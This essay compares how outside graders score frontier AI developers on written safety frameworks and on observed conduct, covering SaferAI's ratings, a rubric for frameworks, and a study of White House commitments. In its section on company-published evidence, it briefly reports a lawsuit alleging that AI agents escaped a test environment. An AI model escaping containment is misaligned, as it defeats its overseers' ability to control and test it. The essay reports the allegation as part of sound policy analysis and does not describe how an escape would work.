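# Grading AI Developers on Stated Safety Policies and on Observed Conduct

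## What a safety scorecard can grade

An AI safety scorecard is a published assessment in which an outside group grades the companies that build the most capable AI systems on how they handle severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over the systems. Graders use policy evidence, which is what a company has written, signed or promised, and conduct evidence, which is what it has observably done or failed to do. Conduct evidence includes the tests a company ran, the documents it published, the promises it broke and its response when something went wrong. A company can do well on one kind of evidence and poorly on the other, so its rank depends partly on which kind the grader counts.

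### The companies and their documents

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all qualify. The standard rises as models improve, so a company that stops improving its models eventually no longer meets it.

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In each area it defines a High level of capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, which could open unprecedented ones.

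A framework works through if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky explains the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In one, OpenAI commits that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, it will not deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

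The condition in such a promise is its trigger. Until it is met, the commitment is untriggered and nobody has seen whether the company will keep it. Karnofsky counts the conditional form as a strength, because people who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do. Someone who expects them late, or never, can sign up and do little beyond running the tests. This makes grading harder, because a promise that has demanded little so far is weak evidence of what the company will do when keeping it requires a major sacrifice.

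It is also not always obvious when a model has met a trigger. A decisive test of a biological threshold would require novices to try to make and release a weapon, so developers use easier tests and leave a safety margin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

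A developer writes a system card, or model card, to report a model's testing and safeguards, and publishes it with the model. OpenAI published one with GPT-5 in 2025. The developer also writes the framework, which contains its promises about models in general. An outsider who wants to know whether the developer ran the promised tests on a particular model usually starts with that model's card.

### From one framework to twelve

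METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December.

The larger push came from governments. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explaining how they will stay below them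 and, in the extreme, not developing or deploying a model at all if they cannot. The commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks by May 2025, and METR still counted twelve that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight signatories. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The promise to publish was about the easiest of the Seoul promises to check, because it had a deadline and didn't depend on any other event. Missing that deadline can be called a lapse,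 meaning a company's failure to do what it promised or what the law required, whether or not harm followed.

Developers revise their frameworks, so a grade for the text applies to only one version. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Governments have also begun to regulate what developers had promised voluntarily. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frameworks and incident reporting, and OpenAI (2026) has published a second framework to explain how its practices correspond to Californian and European rules. Developers are still making voluntary pledges too. In September 2026, six of them signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to the journalist Duball's *White House,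 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Four objects of grading

A grader can read a company's safety policy and check whether it defines its thresholds, names the person who decides, and says what happens if safeguards are late.

A grader can also assess the staff a company hired, the tests it built and the security it paid for to carry out its policy. Much of this is not public. Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might use into four types: structural (organisation charts, public documents), procedural (internal reports), operational (staff interviews) and technical (codebases, monitoring systems). A scorecard compiled from public sources relies heavily on structural information.

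Adherence is how closely a company follows its own framework and commitments. It is clearest when a promise is tested, such as when a trigger is met or a deadline arrives. Such occasions may be rare, and some companies may not have had one.

Finally, a scorecard can grade real-world outcomes, mainly incidents in which a company's AI system caused harm or could have, whether or not the company broke a promise. Outcomes matter most to the public, but they are the hardest to interpret as a sign of how careful a company is, because they also depend on attackers, customers and luck.

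Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer, has a safety framework with numerical thresholds, a risk officer who can stop a release, and a promise to hold back any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards. The written policy earns an A. Larkfield then assigns only four people to its whole testing programme and gives its security team almost no budget, which earns a D for resources. In the spring, its new model crosses the biological threshold just after a rival's launch. Larkfield releases the model on schedule, three weeks before the outside testers finish, and earns an F for adherence. Nobody misuses the model over the following year, so a grader who counts only incidents gives Larkfield an A.

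On the American four-point scale those grades average 2.25, a little above a C, which doesn't describe any part of the company well. If the model had fallen just short of the threshold, Larkfield would not have had to keep its promise, so the adherence grade would be blank. The remaining three grades average 3.0, a B, so Larkfield's average would be 0.75 points higher with the same policy text and the same understaffed testing.

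### The rubric of Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) presented an early systematic scheme for grading frameworks, when only four companies had published a framework. It covers effectiveness, adherence and assurance, with seven criteria and 21 indicators.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework, if followed, keep risks acceptable? | Credibility | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
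| | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; competence; resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| | Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance: can third parties vouch for both? | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
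| | External scrutiny | Expert review; implementation audits |

Among the indicators, a causal pathway is the chain of reasoning that connects a threshold, a test and a safeguard to lower risk. A safety margin might be a promise to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Autonomy means that the people who run the framework are protected from colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team.

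Graders give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They judge how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is proportionate to the stakes. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect the grades. In a survey, outside experts answer a questionnaire. In a Delphi study, the experts see one another's reasoning, discuss it and may revise their grades. In an audit, the auditors get confidential documents and interview staff, which helps most with the adherence criteria. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that few people have the expertise to apply them, and that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart.

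For the adherence category, graders estimate how likely a company is to keep its word, based on whether someone is responsible for the framework, whether staff have reasons to comply and whether anyone is checking. They treat a track record as a sign of competence, but none of the 21 indicators counts promises kept and broken or measures harm in the world. That was reasonable in 2024, when the oldest framework was about a year old and had little history to grade. The rubric therefore covers a framework's text and much of the work behind it, but not whether the company has followed it in practice or what the outcomes were.

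### Would it work, and will the company follow it?

A policy can score well on adherence and badly on effectiveness, or the reverse. A company could promise to run one easy test before each release and keep that promise for years with no effect on risk. Another could promise security that would make its systems safe but that no company yet knows how to build. Stricter commitments are also usually harder to meet, so making a policy more effective can reduce adherence. Alaga and colleagues grade feasibility because a developer might rely on a safeguard and discover too late that nobody can put it in place.

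Other work in the field makes the same distinction. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which test whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. The Seoul text covers thresholds and safeguards in one set of clauses and adherence to them in another, under a separate heading. Karnofsky treats enforcement and design as separate questions. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and each of these requirements is a separate thing to check.

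Combining the answers is harder. Alaga and colleagues recommend against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would have a good average but deserve no praise. For those who want one number anyway, they suggest multiplying the three category scores, each with a weight, as one option. Multiplying penalizes a low score more than averaging does. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 have the same average as 0.6 in all three categories, but their product is 0.126 rather than 0.216. The weights, however, cannot change a ranking, because they multiply into a single constant that scales every company's score equally. A grader who wants adherence to count for more would have to raise its score to a power.

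### Promises on paper and conduct on record

One argument for grading what companies write is that a reader can find a missing threshold in a document before anyone trains the dangerous model. Aviation learned much of its safety practice from accidents, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who rate frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no second attempt to learn from. Once a framework is public, employees, journalists and, increasingly, regulators can also hold the company to specific sentences and compare versions if it later softens them. Public grades may add pressure, since many developers want a reputation for responsibility, and Alaga and colleagues hope this could start a race to the top.

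Those who would rather grade conduct answer that a company can write a policy with little effort. Holding back a finished model costs revenue, so a company that has done it has demonstrated a willingness to act on safety that it could not demonstrate in writing. Alaga and colleagues themselves warn of "safety washing", in which companies present their frameworks as better than they are. Even a more detailed framework may do little to constrain a company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard that mixes policy and conduct, found that five leading developers had expanded their frameworks but that these still had "weak teeth". The people an AI system helps or harms also encounter the system and its safeguards rather than the policy document.

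Developers' record on earlier pledges gives this side some support. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Six months later, when the Seoul commitments appeared, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access for this testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

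Conduct is also a flawed basis for grades, because outsiders see so little of it. Homewood and colleagues note that even a company's directors and senior managers may not know whether staff are following the framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, and standardised external audits did not exist when it appeared. Anyone grading conduct has to rely on what companies disclose and what others uncover, and the amount of this evidence varies greatly between companies. The frameworks, by contrast, are published in full and are all the same kind of document. Stelling and colleagues grade only the frameworks, partly to keep the comparison fair.

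## SaferAI's ratings: grading the written framework alone

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, grades only the text of safety frameworks. Its latest ratings cover the twelve companies that have published a framework under the Seoul commitments. The raters do not consider system cards, research papers or news of how a company has behaved.

### From a sentence to a score

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management standards in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. There are 65 of them, in four dimensions that each make up a quarter of the overall score:

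- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds it sets for dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards that must match them.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards: security against theft of the model, protection against misuse, measures against loss of control, and monitoring after release.
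- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders.

Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. It gives each of the 12 companies a percentage score on each of 65 criteria. A company scores 0% if its framework has nothing on the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges the subject, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, with quotations and suggestions for improvement.

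Under one criterion, SaferAI grades whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every type of risk it covers. The company can give a number or describe a scenario. xAI gave figures for misuse: over a hundred deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. These figures are unusually precise, but xAI set no tolerance for loss of control, so it scored 50%. Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies, because it listed the outcomes it must try to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and scored 10%.

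Meta's overall score is much lower than its 75% on that criterion. It scored only 10% on a related criterion, which requires a tolerance that combines a harm's severity and likelihood. Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on its tolerance. Across all the criteria on setting a tolerance, Meta scored 22%, which is still the best result. Adding the criteria on thresholds brings its score for risk analysis and evaluation to 27%, and averaging all four dimensions gives an overall score of 21%.

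Raters also look at how firmly a company commits itself. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will" because hedged wording gives staff, regulators and the public less to hold the company to. On some criteria, a company can make up for hedging by promising outside audits, since an auditor could check its real practices even without a firm public commitment.

However, the scores do not always separate firm promises from hedged ones. One criterion is a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its Critical level but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Both scored 50%, so readers have to check the published reasons to learn that OpenAI's promise is firm but incomplete and xAI's is heavily hedged.

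### The results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
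| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median is 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. These are not school marks, though. SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach, and it accepts that low scores may be natural in so young a field. A more realistic comparison is with a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve has written on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. (One of SaferAI's tables gives a lower ceiling for risk analysis, 28% instead of 39%, which would bring the total down to 51%. But 28% is just OpenAI's own score, and OpenAI is not the best on every criterion in that dimension.)

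The gap between the median and this ceiling is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%, so good provisions exist but most companies have not adopted them. Some narrower criteria show the same pattern. Anthropic scored 100% for stating how often it will test its models, because it set intervals both in time and in the computing power used for training. Naver, second from last overall, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. They could match Naver's score by adding one sentence to their frameworks, though keeping the promise would take staff and money.

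For some gaps, no company offers an example the others could copy. None of the twelve commits to a process for finding new kinds of risk, and none sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. None states a risk tolerance in terms of both probability and severity. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list open problems in rigorous, quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI. Low scores on these criteria may therefore reflect a lack of established methods as well as a lack of effort.

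Small differences in the table mean little. A criterion of average weight makes up 1/65 of the total, so raising a company from 25% to 50% on it adds about 0.4 points to the overall score. The four dimensions average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind, a gap that two such changes would roughly close. SaferAI acknowledges that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable raters could disagree about it. The 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere is much less sensitive to such disagreements, because closing it would take about 68 such changes, more than the number of criteria.

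G42's third place calls for caution because SaferAI helped write the G42 framework that it graded. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for each of G42's scores, so readers can check them.

Anthropic's score is also out of date. It applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, has main sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports. Notes on the AI Safety Levels, the tiers of safeguards behind many of SaferAI's comments on version 2.2, are now in an appendix. The new text could score higher or lower than 34%. Other frameworks may have changed too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI,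 Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

### Google DeepMind and the narrower evidence

For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI used every public document it could find, including system cards and research. It graded frameworks alone only later. It explained the original scheme in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, describing the aim as assessing how well developers had implemented risk management. It scored companies out of 5, counted anything above 4 as strong, and found that all of them fell far short of that. Google DeepMind came second and, as Chow (2024) reported in TIME, xAI came last.

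By July 2025 SaferAI had narrowed its evidence to companies' written frameworks, which it graded on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) put Meta's score the year before at 14%. Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI and Meta, and was only two points ahead of xAI, which had come last nine months earlier. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contained few solid commitments.

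The narrower evidence probably explains some of Google's fall, because research that could earn credit in 2024 could earn none in 2025. It may not explain all of it, because the companies also revised their frameworks between the two editions. Someone choosing which company to trust with a dangerous model would want the research counted, but it doesn't help a reader who is asking what Google has bound itself to do, because Google can stop the research without breaking a promise.

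In SaferAI's latest ratings, Meta is still just ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta described threat scenarios more explicitly and gave more detail on monitoring after release, while Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other graders ranked Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, which draws on a wider range of evidence, gave it 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes such differences to its focus on explicit commitments, while other graders also count things like research and model cards.

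That cannot be the full explanation, because Google DeepMind also came out ahead when the Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks separately within its July 2026 index, with a C to Meta's C-. The gap is only one step, and companies had revised their policies over the preceding year. Still, people can evidently disagree about which framework is better even when they are grading the frameworks themselves. SaferAI rewards specific promises, and another reader might care more about whether the overall plan makes sense.

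### What the raters cannot see

SaferAI acknowledges that its ratings will be too low for a company with strong internal procedures and a thin framework, and too high for one that ignores its own detailed framework. Its raters cannot identify these companies, and SaferAI says that no outsider can without independent audits. As an example of poor follow-through, it cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The omission did not affect xAI's score, because SaferAI grades only the framework's text.

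SaferAI defends its low scores for companies with thin documents on the grounds that it chose practices it believes companies should describe publicly. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This defense is reasonable for a document meant to make a company accountable, but weaker as a claim about danger, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security details private, and good security prevents theft even if the framework says little about it.

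The method also doesn't assess the quality of a company's commitments. A company can earn points for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. It can promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems. Judging such choices would require internal documents and evidence of whether the safeguards work. Graders using Alaga and colleagues' rubric estimate whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, while SaferAI's raters mostly check whether the framework's parts are present and how fully the company has described them.

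In SaferAI's ratings, Amazon scored highest of the twelve developers on measures to contain its models, with 74%, partly because it spent nearly three pages on its security infrastructure and named specific encryption standards. An outside expert can judge whether those standards suit the threat. xAI, which wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", scored 0%. The scores show that Amazon told the public far more than xAI did, but they are only indirect evidence about whose models would be harder to steal.

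Some of SaferAI's wording obscures the fact that it grades only the written framework. Its description of a 75% score includes the phrase "implementation appears thorough", although the raters have seen no implementation. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) took the scale's wording literally and told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way. A company could score 100% on a criterion the day it published its framework, before carrying out any of it.

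### Is it right to grade only the text?

Besides fairness to companies that publish little, SaferAI has practical reasons for leaving out other documents. Model cards vary in depth even within one company, and a card or research paper may describe something the company did only once. For instance, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look freely for ways to make a model misbehave. If its current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot know whether Anthropic still does it. A framework, by contrast, is a standing commitment, and SaferAI can apply the same criteria to each new version and measure the change.

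Close reading also reveals weaknesses that have not yet appeared in a company's conduct. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. Such clauses make a company's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do.

SaferAI's main argument is that a framework states in advance what a company will do about a risk, which allows others to check whether the company does it. This is largely right. If a company promises to test every three months and then goes four months without a test, anyone with the dates can identify the breach, which they couldn't do if the company had promised only to test "as appropriate". A high score from SaferAI therefore suggests that a company has made promises specific enough for others to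 check.

A weakness of SaferAI's ratings is that they don't change when a developer breaks its written commitments. Suppose SaferAI rated Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that broke its promise by releasing a dangerous model before its outside testers had finished. The promise is firm and specific, so Larkfield would score well both before and after the release. A rival that wrote only that it "may consider" outside tests, but waited for them every time, would score lower.

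The incentives get worse after the breach, because Larkfield's score would fall at the next edition if it rewrote its framework to match what it had done, but would stay the same if it left the broken promise in place. A company that cared only about its rating would be better off breaking a promise than withdrawing it. SaferAI sees part of this danger and warns that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

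A defender could reply that SaferAI can judge how much a company has committed to, while auditors and regulators check whether it has complied. California has a reason to check, since SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. This division of labour is sensible as long as somebody checks compliance and readers see both results, but at present most of that checking is not being done. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that companies' stated plans are an unreliable guide to their conduct.

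SaferAI's hope that better frameworks will make AI safer depends on its stated assumption that a framework's quality is associated with a reduction in risk. The ratings cannot test this assumption because they don't cover what happened after a company wrote its commitments. Testing it would require comparing the scores with a record of which commitments each company kept. SaferAI's published reasons for its scores would be a good place to start, since they already identify the sentences in each company's framework that are firm enough to check.

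## The White House commitments: scoring what companies could be shown to have done

Graders can check whether companies have kept their promises only after the companies have had time to act on them. Leading AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before the first safety framework appeared. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed. SaferAI grades what a company has said it will do, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what it had done, and accepted that evidence only from the company's own publications. A company could therefore lose points for a commitment it had kept but not documented publicly.

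### Eight commitments and thirty indicators

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
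|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming: have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
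| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the researchers searched the company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They counted only what was public by the end of 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI. Two researchers scored every pair separately, supporting each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company's score is the share of the 30 indicators on which it earned a point.

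OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. The average was 53%. The last column below leaves out any indicator on which a company got the point automatically because the promise didn't apply to it.

| Company | Signed | Score | Without automatic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 77% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 77% |
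| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 66% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 46% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 42% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | 30% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 35% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | 31% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 27% |
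| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 13% |

(In their text, Wang and colleagues give Palantir and Scale AI 37% each. The higher figures here come from their full grid of scores, which is also what produces the 53% average.)

The six highest-scoring companies were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, at the time. They averaged 74%, while the others averaged 41%. Part of that gap comes from the rubric, which gave companies two points for sharing information simply because they were members.

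Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, has three and a half times the weight of rewards for reporting flaws, which has two. If each commitment counted equally instead, the average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would move ahead of Google.

### One list for sixteen different companies

Wang and colleagues scored every company on the same 30 indicators, although the companies are in very different businesses. A common list makes the scores comparable and prevents a company from raising its score by promising less than its rivals, as it could if graders only counted breaches. But some promises made little sense for some signatories. Eight of the sixteen had no flagship model that produced audio or images, so they had nothing to mark as AI-generated. The researchers gave all eight full marks for that commitment.

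This is much of why marking AI content has the highest average. Even without the automatic points, the eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%. Apple was the only company to score zero.

Protecting model weights has the lowest average score of any commitment, whether one uses the 17% in Wang and colleagues' summary or the 22.9% in their results. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, so their grid gives it full marks for protecting weights, which adds 6.25 points to the average across the sixteen companies. Scoring Palantir zero instead gives the 17% figure and matches the paper's statement that eleven companies scored zero on this commitment.

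Automatic points can also change the ranking. Palantir is ten points ahead of Adobe in the published grid but about six points behind without the automatic points. It would be better to leave an indicator blank when it doesn't apply and divide by the number of indicators that remain. Otherwise a company with nothing to protect gets the same credit as one with good protections. Commitments that haven't been triggered pose a similar problem.

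### When a company's statement is the only evidence

In this study, a company scored a point if the researchers found a company document that showed it had done what it promised, and zero if they did not. They point out that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, and that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

A zero therefore means different things in different rows. For the seven indicators on public reporting, companies had promised to publish, so a company that published nothing had very probably broken its promise. A zero for protecting model weights may only mean that the company keeps its security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but argue that companies could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal, since at least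 one company met each of the three indicators on weight security.

Scores could also depend on how a company described its work. Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Meta got no point because it had only said that it intended to set one up. The distinction is sensible, but no outsider had seen a working programme at either company. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to customers, but got no point because it had not clearly said that it uses the service to protect its own AI systems.

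Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones. It got no points for either type because it did not say what risks the internal exercises covered or how it ran the external ones. Cohere got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public competition. These scores are weak evidence that Cohere tested its models more thoroughly than Salesforce did.

The study is meant to grade conduct, but some of the evidence it counts is stated policy. For example, OpenAI earned its point for advancing safety research by writing its *Preparedness Framework*, which SaferAI would grade as a set of commitments.

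Wang and colleagues left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer for companies to control their own scores through what they publish. The drawback is that an outside investigation can't lower a score, even if it shows that a company's account of itself is false. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that AI agents had escaped the test environment. A court has yet to decide whether that is true. A grader who reads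 only company documents would see the assurance but couldn't check it.

The scores are most useful as a measure of how much a company lets outsiders check its conduct. A high score is some evidence that the company acted, and a low score is weaker evidence that it didn't. Neither can show that the commitments changed what companies did. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway.

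### Promises too vague to grade

In the seventh commitment, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children. The commitment doesn't define how much of any of these would be enough. Protecting children could mean stopping a model from generating sexual images of them or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, and a company could do one and neglect the other.

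Wang and colleagues graded such promises against standards they set themselves, because the commitments gave none. To earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection qualified. For protecting children, the researchers accepted any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against that goal. Meta got the point for its partnerships with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

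The scores depend as much on the researchers' criteria as on the companies' conduct, and a different team could reasonably have chosen other criteria. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education and literacy. The researchers withheld OpenAI's point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. The team itself questions whether commitments this general mean anything.

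They advise governments to write specific promises, fit them to each company's business and require regular public reports on them. Anthropic already had a web page that matched each of its voluntary commitments to what it had done. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations were asking the White House to publish its newer voluntary framework on AI security, which outsiders can't use to score companies until they can read it.

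Even when a company's promises are public, its grade can depend on which promise the grader checks. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to work inside the company. OpenAI says this fulfils its commitments under a 2026 White House accord, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that plausible. But he also points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and that the agreements fall short of that pledge.

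### AI Lab Watch: scoring actions and listing promises separately

A grader can avoid relying on vague promises by scoring companies on what they ought to do. Zach Stein-Perlman took this approach in AI Lab Watch, which he maintained until September 2025. He listed actions that would make advanced AI safer and scored companies on whether they were taking them, so a company could score badly for inaction even if it had promised nothing.

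He also kept a page listing the companies' commitments, but AI Lab Watch describes that page as "not connected to the scorecard", so the promises listed there did not add to a company's score.

Stein-Perlman still saw value in commitments. He argued that a company which identifies a good action should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is carrying it out. An announcement makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and encourages others to do the same. He also wanted companies to distinguish binding commitments from plans. If a measure would be costly and ineffective for one company acting alone, he suggested that the company commit to it on condition that all its main rivals do too.

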